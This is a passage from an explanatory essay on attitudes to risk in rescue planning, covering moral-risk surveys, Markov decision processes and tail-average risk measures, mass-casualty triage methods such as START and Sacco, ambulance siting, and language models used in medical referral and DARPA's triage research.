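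Mandel found that the effect disappeared when the programmes were described in full, or when the word "exactly" was added before the number. The second finding is more convincing, because adding "exactly" keeps the emphasis on lives saved. James Druckman also tried a full description, and 43% of people chose the certain programme, compared with 68% when the wording stressed lives saved and 23% when it stressed deaths. His result fits Mandel's explanation, but it also fits the theory that people react to gains and losses, since a full description mentions both. Either way, a survey for a rescue centre should say what happens to everybody.

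### Asking what morality requires

Yeo objects that most of these studies ask what people prefer, which may differ from what they think is right. A squeamish person might prefer not to do something they believe is morally required. Asking which option is "morally better" doesn't solve the problem, because an option can be better without being required.

In Yeo's study, a ship's captain finds 50 people on an island in a storm. The captain can try a rescue with a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody, or save 45 for certain, chosen by lot. Other participants read a version in which the choice was between a 10% chance of saving everyone and saving five for certain. Participants in both versions said whether the captain must choose the gamble, must choose the certain rescue, or may do either. These answers count as moral risk seeking, risk aversion and risk neutrality,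 respectively. Another group answered the same questions about a toxic gas that a bystander could spread over everyone or concentrate on a few.

The design isolates attitudes to risk well. The expected number of survivors is the same for both options, and so is each person's chance of survival. Nobody can therefore choose the certain rescue on the grounds that one victim has a stronger claim, as they could in Thoma's case.

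Yeo recruited 400 people online, but about half failed an attention check, leaving 98 usable answers on the rescue and 103 on the gas. Risk aversion was the least common view in both cases. For the rescue, 22, 36 and 40 is the only three-way split of the 98 people that produces the published test statistic, so 22% thought the captain had to take the certain rescue. For the gas, the risk-averse share was either 23% or 27%.

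Neither result differs significantly from an even three-way split (p = 0.065 and 0.081), so Yeo is right not to claim that risk aversion is the least popular view in general. But an even split would still give risk aversion only a third. Allowing for sampling error, its observed share of 22 out of 98 is consistent with a true share of roughly 15% to 32%, far from a majority. The larger worry is that people who pass an attention check in an online survey may not think like everyone else.

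The answers didn't clearly depend on whether the chance of success was 10% or 90%. With money, people tend to gamble on long shots and avoid risk when the odds are good. If choices about lives don't follow this pattern, a designer could use one parameter for all odds, but groups of about 50 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Yeo also ran the poisoning case and a gas case with a single victim, again with a 10% version of each. The 97 usable answers on the poisoning case were almost evenly divided, so caution was somewhat more popular than in the island rescue. Of the 92 usable answers on the gas case, about half said that either option was allowed, which was the most common view.

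### Whether many people would take the certain rescue

Thoma expects that "many human agents" would go to Accident 1 if they had time to think. The surveys make it unlikely that most would do so out of risk aversion. In Yeo's case, the certain rescue saves as many lives on average as the risky one, yet only 22% thought it was required. In Thoma's case, it saves half a life fewer on average, which should make it less attractive.

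People might still choose Accident 1 because they feel that the lone victim has the strongest claim. They may also respond to the wording, because Thoma describes the options in terms of people saved and doesn't say outright that the three at Accident 2 will die if the team goes elsewhere. Researchers could test these explanations by giving one group her description and another group a full one, and by adding a version in which all four people are at the same accident.

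Her argument can hold without a majority, though, as long as the cautious choice is morally acceptable, and Yeo's numbers give some support for that. Of the 98 people, either 58 or 62 accepted the certain rescue, depending on which of the two larger groups said that either rescue was allowed, and 76 accepted the gamble. But the options they judged had equal averages, and some of them might not accept caution that saves fewer lives on average.

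### Whether a majority should bind the designer

Some researchers collect the public's answers to moral dilemmas so that designers can build them into machines. This is appealing for a public rescue centre because the public pays for the service and may need it.

However, a majority can depend on details that shouldn't matter. Rewording the epidemic question reversed the majority's preference. Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara changed people's answers to the same question by first showing them different patterns of death tolls from other events, so a survey taken after a plane crash might give a different result from one taken a month earlier. People also pay less attention to each life as the number at risk grows, and the fact that this is common doesn't justify building it into a rescue centre's system.

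The public and professionals may also disagree. In a Swedish study of traffic safety, ordinary people wanted to prevent frequent accidents with one death rather than rare large ones. Among public administrators, about 40% favored each option and the rest were indifferent.

Taking the average doesn't help either. If a third of the public wants certainty, a third wants the gamble and a third doesn't mind, the average is a mild position that two-thirds of them reject. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that language models' attitudes to risk vary little and are close to the human average, while people's vary widely. A centre built on such a model might therefore start with a roughly average attitude that nobody had chosen.

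Surveys are more useful for finding out what people would object to. If a majority accepts each option, as in Yeo's rescue, the designer can choose on other grounds, such as the number of lives saved over many calls. If a large majority still thinks an option is wrong after reading a full description, seeing the likely totals and answering both versions of the question, the designer should have a very good reason before building it in. Even then, the majority shouldn't always decide, since people in towns could easily outvote the farmer at the end of the valley.

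## Planning when decisions follow one another

The centre's software has to apply the chosen attitude to risk across a series of linked decisions, no matter whose attitude it is. A team that leaves for one accident can't attend the next, and new information often arrives between making a plan and acting on it. Under these conditions, some formulas that work well for a single choice produce contradictory recommendations.

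### One team and two calls

Planners usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- The states are the situations the centre can be in, such as "team free, two accidents reported".
- The actions are what it can do in each state.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action.
- The rewards are the points it earns along the way, here one per life saved.

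"Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

Suppose both accidents are reported at nine o'clock. If the team goes to Accident 1, which is close, it will save one person and be back by ten. If it goes to Accident 2, which is far away, it will have a 50% chance of saving three people and will be gone all day. There is a 60% chance of another call at ten, and if that call comes, a free team would be certain to save one person.

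The planner works backwards. At ten, a free team is worth 0.6 expected lives and an absent one is worth nothing. At nine, Accident 1 is therefore worth 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and Accident 2 is worth 1.5, so even a risk-neutral planner chooses the certain rescue. The general rule, which engineers call the Bellman equation, is:

Value of a state = the highest value, over all actions, of (expected reward now + expected value of the next state)

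### Why training on expected reward makes a system risk neutral

After each trial, a reinforcement learning system moves its estimate of an action's value a small step towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of the next state. Half of the trials at Accident 2 earn 3 and half earn 0, so the estimate settles near 1.5. It would settle at the same number if every trial earned exactly 1.5. The estimate doesn't reflect the spread of rewards, so a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate is risk neutral about reward.

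*Deep CPT-RL* (Markowitz, Chau and Wang, 2021) notes that developers often compensate by showing the system rare problem cases more often than they occur, which can make it worse at common ones. This also changes the system's attitude to risk without anyone writing the change down. If the simulator makes the response to Accident 2 fail 70% of the time instead of 50%, the system learns a value of 0.9 for Accident 2, and the centre goes to Accident 1.

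The discount factor also needs to be chosen carefully. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) defines the standard objective as the expected sum of rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor once for each step of delay. At a typical factor of 0.95, a life saved 14 steps from now counts for less than half as much as a life saved now, which few rescue services would defend.

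### Six axioms for a robot's measure of risk

To replace the expected reward, a designer needs some other measure of risk. Majumdar and Pavone's six axioms for the deposit that a robot's owner should pay against damage give one way to judge the candidates:

1. Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
2. Translation invariance: a fixed extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
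3. Positive homogeneity: if every cost doubles, so does the deposit.
4. Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.
5. Comonotone additivity: if two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
6. Law invariance: if two robots have the same possible costs with the same probabilities, their deposits are equal.

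| Measure | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|
| Average, worst case, tail average | None |
| Mean plus standard semi-deviation | 5 |
| Cost that the robot has at most a set chance of exceeding | 4 |
| Exponential utility | 3, 4, 5 |
| Mean plus λ × variance | 1, 3, 4, 5 |

An example with two robots shows the failure in the third row. Suppose each robot has an independent 20% chance of causing £100 of damage, and the agency requires the owner to deposit the smallest amount that the total damage has at most a 30% chance of exceeding. Each robot alone needs no deposit. Together they have a 36% chance of causing at least one loss, so the agency requires £100.

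Law invariance is better suited to money than to lives, because it rules out any concern for who bears a risk. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that axioms 4 and 5 apply to low-level control. A humanoid robot can't treat keeping its torso upright and watching a target as separate tasks, so it is unclear what the separate deposits would mean.

A measure can satisfy all six axioms and still contradict itself when decisions follow one another.

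### A plan that the centre abandons on arrival

Suppose that on half of all calls, the team finds that nobody can be saved. On the other half, it faces the usual choice between saving one person for certain and a 50% chance of saving three. The centre uses a tail average over the worst 80% of cases.

| Option if the call is survivable | Judged before the call | Judged on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Certain rescue | 0.3 × 1 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 1 |
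| Gamble | 0.05 × 3 / 0.8 = 0.1875 | 0.3 × 3 / 0.8 = 1.125 |

Before the call, the hopeless cases make up 50 of the worst 80 percentage points. If the centre plans the certain rescue, one person survives in each of the other 30. If it plans the gamble, failures account for another 25, and three people survive in only the remaining 5. The centre therefore plans the certain rescue. Once the team finds a survivable accident, the hopeless cases no longer count, and the same rule now leads the centre to choose the gamble.

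*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) defines an agent as time consistent if the plan that is optimal at the start stays optimal at every later decision. A centre that maximises expected lives saved is time consistent here, because the gamble has the higher expected number of lives saved both before the call (0.75 against 0.5) and on arrival (1.5 against 1). A centre that maximises the tail average is not time consistent in this example for any fraction between 75% and 87.5%.

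Choosing a different measure from the same family doesn't help much. Shapiro and Li report in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) that among measures satisfying axioms 1 to 4 and 6, only the average and the worst case can be built up step by step from measures of the same kind.

### Carrying the risk level forward

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues try to keep the system to its plan by adding a running risk level to the state, which starts at 80% in the example. Survivable calls are 50% of all calls but only 37.5% of the worst 80% (30 points out of 80), which is 0.75 times their normal share. When the team finds a survivable accident, the planner multiplies the risk level by that factor, giving 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. Over the worst 60% of cases, the gamble scores 0.5 and the certain rescue scores 1, so the centre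 keeps to its plan.

Good news lowers the risk level and makes the system more cautious, while bad news raises it and makes the system bolder. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, show this in a simulated grid with a reward of 3 on one side, a loss of 2 for giving up on the other, and a lava pit along the bottom that carries a loss of 15. An agent that starts at the top with a risk level of 18% heads for the reward and keeps going even after slipping to the row above the lava, whereas an agent that started on that row with the same 18% would give up.

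The risk level can be any number between 0 and 1, so Chow and colleagues' program calculates values at 21 levels and interpolates between them. They believed that with enough levels the program could get arbitrarily close to the best policy, and many later papers built on the method. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed that this belief is false.

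In the counterexample, a system that maximises the average of its worst 50% of cases starts in one of two states with equal probability. One state pays 10. The other offers a choice between 0 for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100. The method calculates a best score of 4, but the best achievable score is 0, from refusing the gamble. At the risk level the method calculates, the two options tie, and a system that broke the tie in favour of the gamble would score −14. The error arises because the method in effect lets the system choose its action after seeing which cases the tail average will emphasise, when it has to choose first.

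The method gives the right answer in the rescue example, and it still works for evaluating a fixed policy. But Godbout and Durand proved that a single policy that chooses actions from the state and the risk level can't always be optimal for every starting level. This matters to companies that sell one trained system with an adjustable risk level. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each level that users want.

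An older method, which Hau and colleagues confirm is correct, tracks the reward so far instead. The planner picks a target and tries to keep the average shortfall below it small. It scores each plan as the target minus the average shortfall divided by 0.8, and tries different targets to find the highest score. In the rescue example, the best target is one life. The certain rescue then has an average shortfall of 0.5, so its score is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375, which is the correct tail average. On arrival, the certain rescue always meets the target and the gamble misses it half the time, so the centre still chooses the certain rescue.

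Researchers have considered this method impractical because rewards can add up to any number, which creates a huge set of states. That objection is weaker here because lives saved are whole numbers, so the number of states is multiplied only by the number of possible totals.

### Protection against wrong probabilities

Chow and colleagues also proved that a tail average equals the expected score after an adversary has changed the model's probabilities to make that score as bad as possible. The adversary can multiply the chance of any complete sequence of events by at most a fixed budget. With a budget of 1/0.8 = 1.25, the expected score equals the average over the worst 80% of cases.

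When help arrives at a survivable accident, the adversary can raise the gamble's chance of failure from 50% to 62.5%. The expected number saved is then 0.375 × 3 = 1.125, the same as the tail average. So a designer who values every life equally and sees no merit in caution for its own sake can still use a tail average to guard against optimistic estimates. This seems a better argument for the tail average than most appeals to risk aversion, especially when one program supplies the same estimate to every centre.

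Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. They planned routes on an accurate map, then gave each obstacle a 50% chance of moving to a neighbouring cell. In 400 runs, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times. A policy that minimised the average cost of the worst 11% of cases failed five times, and the cost of its successful routes was only 4% higher. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this test, because moving an obstacle changes the cost of being in a cell, not the chance of reaching it.

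The protection has limits. Godbout and Durand point out that the adversary can only multiply probabilities, so an event with zero probability in the model still has zero probability afterwards. If the designers forgot that the bridge could collapse, the tail average will not include a collapse. The budget is also the same for every estimate, whether it comes from 10,000 ambulance journeys or from a guess.

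False extremes cause the opposite problem. Shapiro and Li show that a tiny probability of a large enough loss can move a tail average by any amount. Suppose a data error adds a 0.1% chance of 10,000 deaths to some option. The expected number of deaths rises by about 10, but the average over the worst 10% of cases rises by about 100.

### Ways to stop the centre changing its mind

In the example with hopeless calls, the centre ends up either always taking the certain rescue or always gambling. The first policy saves an average of 0.5 people per call overall and 0.375 in the worst 80% of cases. The second saves an average of 0.75 overall and 0.1875 in the worst 80%.

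Committing to the starting plan gives the first result. The drawback, as with the closed bridge, is that the team then turns down a gamble only because of something it knows didn't happen. Commitment makes more sense if a regulator will judge the centre on its worst 80% of calls over the year, because the hopeless calls then affect the figure.

Majumdar and Pavone prefer a nested risk measure, which at each step takes the tail average of the next step's scores. On arrival the gamble scores 1.125. Before the call, the centre faces a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 1.125, and the average over the worst 80% is 0.42. The centre plans to gamble and does so. The drawback is that the score is hard to explain, since 0.42 isn't the worst-80% average of either policy. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which nested measures are consistent but hard to interpret, while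 single tail averages are easy to interpret but inconsistent.

Nesting can also make a system far too cautious, because the adversary gets a fresh budget at every step. With a budget of 1.25 per step, it can make a ten-step run of bad luck more than nine times as likely. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4 over a 90% chance of gaining 2, because that chance comes with a one-in-10,000 risk of losing 5. In the rescue case, though, nesting leads to bolder choices than commitment. Under a single budget, the adversary makes survivable calls rarer at first, and so has more of its budget left to make the gamble fail.

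Exponential utility avoids the conflict. As with any expected utility, the hopeless calls don't affect the choice, so the switching point is still k = 0.481. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, explain that exponential utility is the only curved function of total reward with its own version of the Bellman equation. Other utility functions are consistent too, but the planner must track how many people it has already saved. With square-root utility, a team that has saved nobody takes the certain rescue, while a team that has saved one person takes the gamble, because its expected utility is 1.5, compared with 1.41 for the certain rescue.

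Exponential utility is hard to specify because its parameter, k, has no obvious meaning. Marthe and colleagues therefore calculate the best policy for every value of k at once. They prove that the resulting list of policies is finite, so a designer can search it for the policy that scores best on a measure people understand, such as a tail average. In the rescue example, the list has two policies, and the certain rescue has the better worst-80% average. In larger problems, the list may not include the best possible policy for the chosen measure. Their own test also involved managing warehouse stock rather than rescues.

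Discounting can bring the inconsistency back. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) describes a chooser who repeatedly faces the same two gambles. The chooser picks the one with the lower average the first time and the other from then on, because discounting has shrunk the stakes. A rescue centre with k = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.95 would take the certain rescue today but plan to gamble on an identical call five steps later. If it restarts the discounting when that call arrives, it will take the certain rescue instead.

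A system that maximises the average within a limit on risk can also reverse its plans. Suppose the centre may accept at most a 60% chance of saving nobody. Before the call, the gamble has a 75% chance of saving nobody, so the centre must plan the certain rescue. On arrival, that chance is only 50%, so the centre can switch to the gamble and does. To prevent this, the planner can carry forward the unused allowance. Hopeless calls use up 50 of the 60 percentage points. The other 10 are left for the survivable half of calls, so on arrival the team may accept a 20% chance of saving nobody (10 out of 50), which rules out the gamble.

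Limiting the risk of each separate action never makes the system reverse an earlier plan, but it doesn't control the total risk. Ten actions that each have an independent 5% chance of disaster together have about a 40% chance of causing at least one.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests are nearly all simulations, and few involve rescue. *Situation Aware Frontier Prioritization for Quadruped Search and Rescue* (2026) tested ways for a four-legged robot to choose where to search next. In a cluttered building with two victims, a method labelled "risk-aware exploration" completed 19 of 20 runs and found 1.95 victims on average. These averages and success rates don't show whether the method found fewer victims on average in exchange for more reliable results.

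*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) extends nested tail averages to systems that can't observe their state directly, such as a team that doesn't know whether anyone is alive under the rubble. On standard test problems, its planners' worst outcomes were better than those of risk-neutral planners.

The most informative measurements come from *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (Patel and Ruszczyński, 2026), which simulates an underwater vehicle that collects information and has to reach a transmission point to deliver it. To make the vehicle cautious, Patel and Ruszczyński changed one step of the training so that it draws two simulated next states instead of one and learns from the worse. For Accident 2, the worse of two draws is 3 only if both succeed, which happens 25% of the time, so the gamble scores 0.75. This method applies Buchak's rule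 with r(p) = p² at every step.

They compared this policy with a risk-neutral one in 300 new environments. The vehicle was never destroyed while either policy was being trained, so the last two rows show how they perform when the model is wrong. The shortfall is the average amount by which results fall below the mean, counting results above the mean as zero.

| Chance of destruction | Mean reward, risk neutral | Mean reward, worse of two | Shortfall, risk neutral | Shortfall, worse of two |
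|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 229.3 | 220.0 | 742.4 | 719.1 |
| 5% | 127.2 | 129.4 | 211.1 | 186.2 |
| 10% | 38.0 | 51.7 | 122.3 | 111.7 |

Caution reduced the mean reward by 4% when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the cautious policy did better on both measures, as one would expect from the adversary argument. It transmitted sooner and avoided long journeys with a full load.

The 36% gain in the last row could be luck, because the results vary so much. With shortfalls of this size, the standard error of each mean is at least 13, about as large as the gap of 13.6 between the two means. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than these standard errors imply, because both policies faced the same environments.

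Patel and Ruszczyński also tried a cautious rule of thumb based on a single threshold. With no destruction, its mean reward was 61.8 and its shortfall was 805.4, both worse than the risk-neutral policy's.

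## Triage and emergency dispatch systems

Emergency services had to choose between casualties long before planning software existed. *Triage in medicine* contrasts well-resourced hospitals, which treat the sickest patients first, with disaster teams and modern armies, which usually aim for the best overall results. Each approach has an implicit objective, though the people who follow it may never have seen it written as a formula.

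### Sorting casualties into categories

The best-known method for incidents with many casualties is START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment. Responders first set aside people who can walk and people they judge beyond help. They sort the rest into "immediate" and "delayed" by quick checks of breathing, circulation and response to commands. Ambulances then take everyone in the immediate group before anyone in the delayed group.

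START does not account for the number of ambulances or how fast each patient is getting worse. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* points out that treating the worst injured first gives poor results when resources are scarce, because patients with better chances of survival die while they wait.

Responders also put casualties in the wrong category. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* describes a study of 100 trauma patients in which START rated 33% as less urgent than they were and 12% as more urgent. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* reports a field test in which police, fire and ambulance crews using that newer, faster method put 80% of casualties in the right category.

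### Two ambulances and four casualties

Suppose four people are hurt and two ambulances are at the scene. Each can take one person to hospital now and come back for another.

| Casualty | Chance of survival if moved now | If moved later | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

If all four had to wait, 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.7 = 1.75 people would survive on average. Moving someone now raises that average by the gain in the last column, so the centre saves the most people on average by moving the two with the largest gains.

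| Rule | Who goes first | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | B and D | 2.40 |
| Lowest later chance | C and B | 2.20 |
| Highest chance now | D and A | 2.10 |

The second rule uses an ambulance to raise C's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, while D's falls by 25. Over five such incidents, one more person dies on average than if the ambulance had taken D. The third rule transports A, who loses little by waiting.

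The centre's attitude to risk matters less here than in Thoma's rescue case. If the four people's fates are independent, a risk-averse centre also moves B and D. The only advantage of moving B and C is that it raises the chance of all four surviving from 2.3% to 3.4%, so only a strongly risk-seeking centre, or one whose sole aim is that nobody dies, would choose it.

### The Sacco method

The Sacco method does this calculation for a whole incident. Its developers, Navin, Sacco and McGHI (2009), in *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims*, give each casualty 0 to 4 points for breathing rate, pulse and movement, so scores run from 0 to 12. The software then decides how many people with each score to move in each half-hour, and makes the following total as high as possible:

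Expected survivors = sum over all scores and periods of (number moved) × (chance of survival if moved then)

A dispatch plan can't schedule more people in a period than the ambulances can carry, or schedule anyone twice. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds the best plan in seconds. Each survivor counts as one, so the method is risk neutral about lives.

The survival chances come from a Pennsylvania trauma registry, and 11 experts estimated how fast untreated casualties would deteriorate. For people with penetrating injuries, such as gunshot wounds, the estimates include:

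| First score | Chance of survival now | After 30 minutes | Loss from waiting | START category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 71% | None | Delayed |
| 7 | 54% | 23% | 31 points | Delayed |
| 6 | 37% | 13% | 24 points | Delayed |
| 4 | 13% | 4% | 9 points | Immediate |

START therefore moves the person with a score of 4 before the one with a score of 7, who has much more to lose.

Navin and co-authors compared the two methods in 18 simulations with 60 casualties each. In three of them, the casualties had the same mix of penetrating injuries, and about 18.6 would have survived if everyone had been treated at once. START gives a range of results because it doesn't fix the order within a category.

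| People the ambulances can move per half-hour | Expected survivors, Sacco | Expected survivors, START |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.0 | 10.5–12.2 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 5.2–7.9 |
| 6 | 11.2 | 0.8–4.3 |

In the simulations, the Sacco method's advantage over START grows as transport gets scarcer, since the order of evacuation hardly matters if everyone leaves quickly. The simulations can't show that the method saves lives in practice. They score both methods with the same survival and deterioration estimates that the Sacco software uses to make its plans, so START could not have scored higher.

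Independent evidence is more limited. In *Management of mass casualty incidents*, Suda, Franke and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research for a German guideline and concluded that no triage method is demonstrably best in every respect. One study in their review applied several methods to the records of 530,695 trauma patients. When one survivor and one patient who died were chosen at random, the survivor had the better Sacco score 88% of the time, compared with 85% for START. These patients weren't in mass casualty incidents, and predicting who will die doesn't establish whom to move first.

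In an exercise described in *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, responders scored 92% of casualties correctly with the Sacco method and 71% with START. They still preferred START, wrongly believing it was faster and more accurate. Responders who can't use software could carry a printed order of priority, which did almost as well as the full calculation in simulations.

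Armies may also have goals other than saving lives. *Reasoning about Medical Triage Optimization with Logic Programming* (2025) describes "reverse triage", which favours soldiers who can return to duty soonest. The same software could serve that goal if someone changed the values it sums.

### Where to station ambulances

An ambulance service chooses where to put its stations before anyone calls, and that choice affects who survives. Many services use a response-time target, commonly to reach 90% of urgent calls within eight minutes. This target is a minimum standard with an abrupt cut-off, like those a designer might set for the rescue centre.

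Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, propose choosing sites by the expected number of survivors instead. They use cardiac arrest because researchers have measured how survival falls with delay. One estimate, from Ontario, is:

Chance of survival = 1 / (1 + e^(0.679 + 0.262t)), where t is the response time in minutes

The estimated chance of survival is 28% with a one-minute response, 23% with two minutes, 5.9% with eight and 4.6% with nine. Cutting a response from two minutes to one therefore raises the chance of survival almost four times as much as cutting it from nine to eight, but only the second cut improves performance against an eight-minute target.

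In an example from the paper, two towns are 18 minutes apart, with ten patients in one and one in the other. A station halfway between them reaches all 11 patients in nine minutes, which meets a nine-minute target, but the Ontario formula estimates that it saves only 0.5 people on average. A station in the larger town saves an estimated 3.4, but lowers the chance of survival for the patient in the smaller town from 4.6% to 0.5%.

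Erkut and his co-authors used data from Edmonton, Canada, to compare ways of choosing sites for between one and 16 ambulance stations. Sites chosen to meet a response-time target gave up to 7.7% fewer expected survivors than sites chosen to maximise survival, and sites chosen to minimise average distance gave up to 23.5% fewer. Under the response-time target, adding a ninth station reduced expected survivors because the model moved stations to bring distant calls just inside the time limit.

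They also report that the best sites stayed the same under three different survival curves. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because one of the curves was another divided by two, and halving everyone's chances can't change which sites save the most people. Their model covers only cardiac arrest, and delay may matter differently for a stroke or a road accident.

Choosing station locations to maximise survivors tends to favour dense areas, where one station reaches more people. People in remote areas can reasonably object. The paper argues that equal access also values lives differently, because saving one person in a remote area can cost as much as saving several in a city. Common North American response-time targets are already a compromise, allowing nine minutes in cities, 15 in rural areas and 30 in wilderness. A service that wants to guarantee remote areas a minimum standard could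 add it as a limit and maximise survivors within it, which would at least show how many fewer people survive because of the guarantee.

*Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (2025) reviews later work that also chooses hospitals by expected survivors and uses Markov decision processes to decide which ambulance to send.

### Telling a language model what to prioritise

People now ask chatbots whether to go to hospital. The right answer depends on how likely an emergency is and how much worse it is to miss one than to send someone unnecessarily. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad, the chatbot should refer anyone whose chance of having one exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

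Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* to study why ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had caught only 48% of emergencies in an earlier test. They asked GPT-5-mini, the model the service reportedly ran on, for probabilities and recommendations separately. The model ranked patients well by urgency. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals.

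The 64 emergencies in this test seem to be 16 versions each of only four medical cases, so the exact figures deserve little weight. In a larger set with 640 emergencies, many of them borderline, the rise was about 30%. Other models caught at least 94% of the 64 emergencies without any instruction, but their answers implied very different priorities. A hospital that doesn't state a priority in its prompt therefore gets the default of its supplier's model.

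### In the Moment

DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called In the Moment to build systems that decide as trusted people would when experts disagree about the right answer (DARPA 2022). In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the programme's manager, Turek, defines trust as a person's willingness to hand over difficult decisions. In Clatterbuck and colleagues' terms, the programme is building proxy agents rather than off-the-shelf tools.

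In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios about six attributes of a decision-maker, including fairness, utilitarianism and risk aversion. They labelled each possible answer, for example as showing high or low risk aversion. They then told a language model which attribute to show and how strongly, sampled five answers under that instruction and five under its opposite, and chose the answer that came up most often under the first relative to the second.

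Without instructions, the best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, matched the "high" labels 49% of the time and the "low" labels 51%. With the full method, it matched the "high" labels 83% of the time and the "low" labels 86%. Risk aversion was one of the harder attributes to control. Only eight scenarios test it, so one changed answer moves the score by 12.5 percentage points.

One of these scenarios shows how hard it is to isolate risk aversion. A medic and an inexperienced assistant have six patients. They can treat all six together, which gives each patient a moderate chance of survival. Alternatively, they can divide the patients, so that the three treated by the medic have a high chance and the three treated by the assistant have a low one. The dataset labels the second option as highly risk averse.

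That label is defensible if a moderate chance means 50%, a high one 80% and a low one 20%. Three people then survive on average either way, but the variance in the number of survivors is 1.5 if all six have a moderate chance and 0.96 if three have a high chance and three a low one. This is Keeney's conflict again, because equal chances make the number of survivors less predictable. A medic who treats all six together out of fairness would therefore count as having low risk aversion. When the researchers prompted Llama 2 to show high risk aversion, its answer matched the label, but the main reason it gave was that treating everyone together would lower overall survival. A risk-neutral medic could give the same reason.

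In *DecisionFlow* (2025), other researchers reuse the dataset but change what the attribute means. They tell models with "low risk aversion" to be risk seeking, which leaves no setting for a risk-neutral medic.

The programme's latest triage results no longer include risk aversion. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested four attributes: blaming patients for their injuries, favouring one's own unit, protecting oneself, and searching for new patients instead of staying with current ones. They measured these attributes in 64 military medical staff and showed them decisions by different systems. Participants chose a system matched to them over an unmatched one in 85% of forced choices. They also trusted closer matches more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounts for roughly 5% of the variation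 in trust.

These results measure medics' willingness to delegate and don't show whether more casualties would survive. A medic who favours his own unit may well trust a system that also favours it, even though a wounded civilian would have good reason to object.

DARPA (2023) had planned to move from small units to mass casualty events in the second phase. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, written by one of the developers, that phase began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity, and aims to let AI systems decide without a human in the loop. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes trade-offs in cybersecurity between keeping data confidential, intact and available.

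### Errors in the survival estimates

A model is calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the people it gives a 60% chance of survival do survive. It discriminates well if survivors tend to get higher estimates than people who die. Developers often report discrimination, but that isn't enough for triage, because a model could rank A, B, C and D perfectly by their chance of survival without showing that B loses most by waiting.

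Yamin and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested discriminated well but were poorly calibrated. For a yes-or-no referral, a hospital can compensate by moving the threshold until the model does well on local cases that doctors have reviewed. Moving a threshold won't fix a Sacco-style planner, because it compares how much probabilities change over time.

A model can also be accurate for most people and wrong for some. In the Sacco data, a score of 4 means a 37% chance of survival after a blunt injury but 13% after a penetrating one, so using the blunt-injury table for a gunshot victim with that score would greatly overestimate their chance of survival. In one study reviewed by Suda and colleagues, a military triage method discriminated fairly well among adults under 65, scoring 0.73 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but scored only 0.62 among older people.

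Choosing the highest estimates creates a further bias, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. Suppose going first would raise each of ten casualties' survival probability by 0.30, but the estimates of this gain have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two highest estimates will average about 0.43, so a centre that chooses those two casualties will save fewer people than it predicted, even though its estimates are right on average across all ten.

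The remedy is to move each estimate towards the typical value, moving less reliable estimates further. If gains usually average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a rough estimate of 0.35 with an error of 0.1 should fall to about 0.28. A careful estimate of 0.30 with an error of 0.03 should fall only to 0.29, so the person with the careful estimate should have priority. Without this correction, the planner favours people whose estimates are least reliable at every centre that uses the same software.

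### Predictions that fulfil themselves

If a centre always leaves casualties like C until later, only 5% of them will survive. Its records will make them look nearly hopeless and won't show that 10% would have survived if the centre had put them first.

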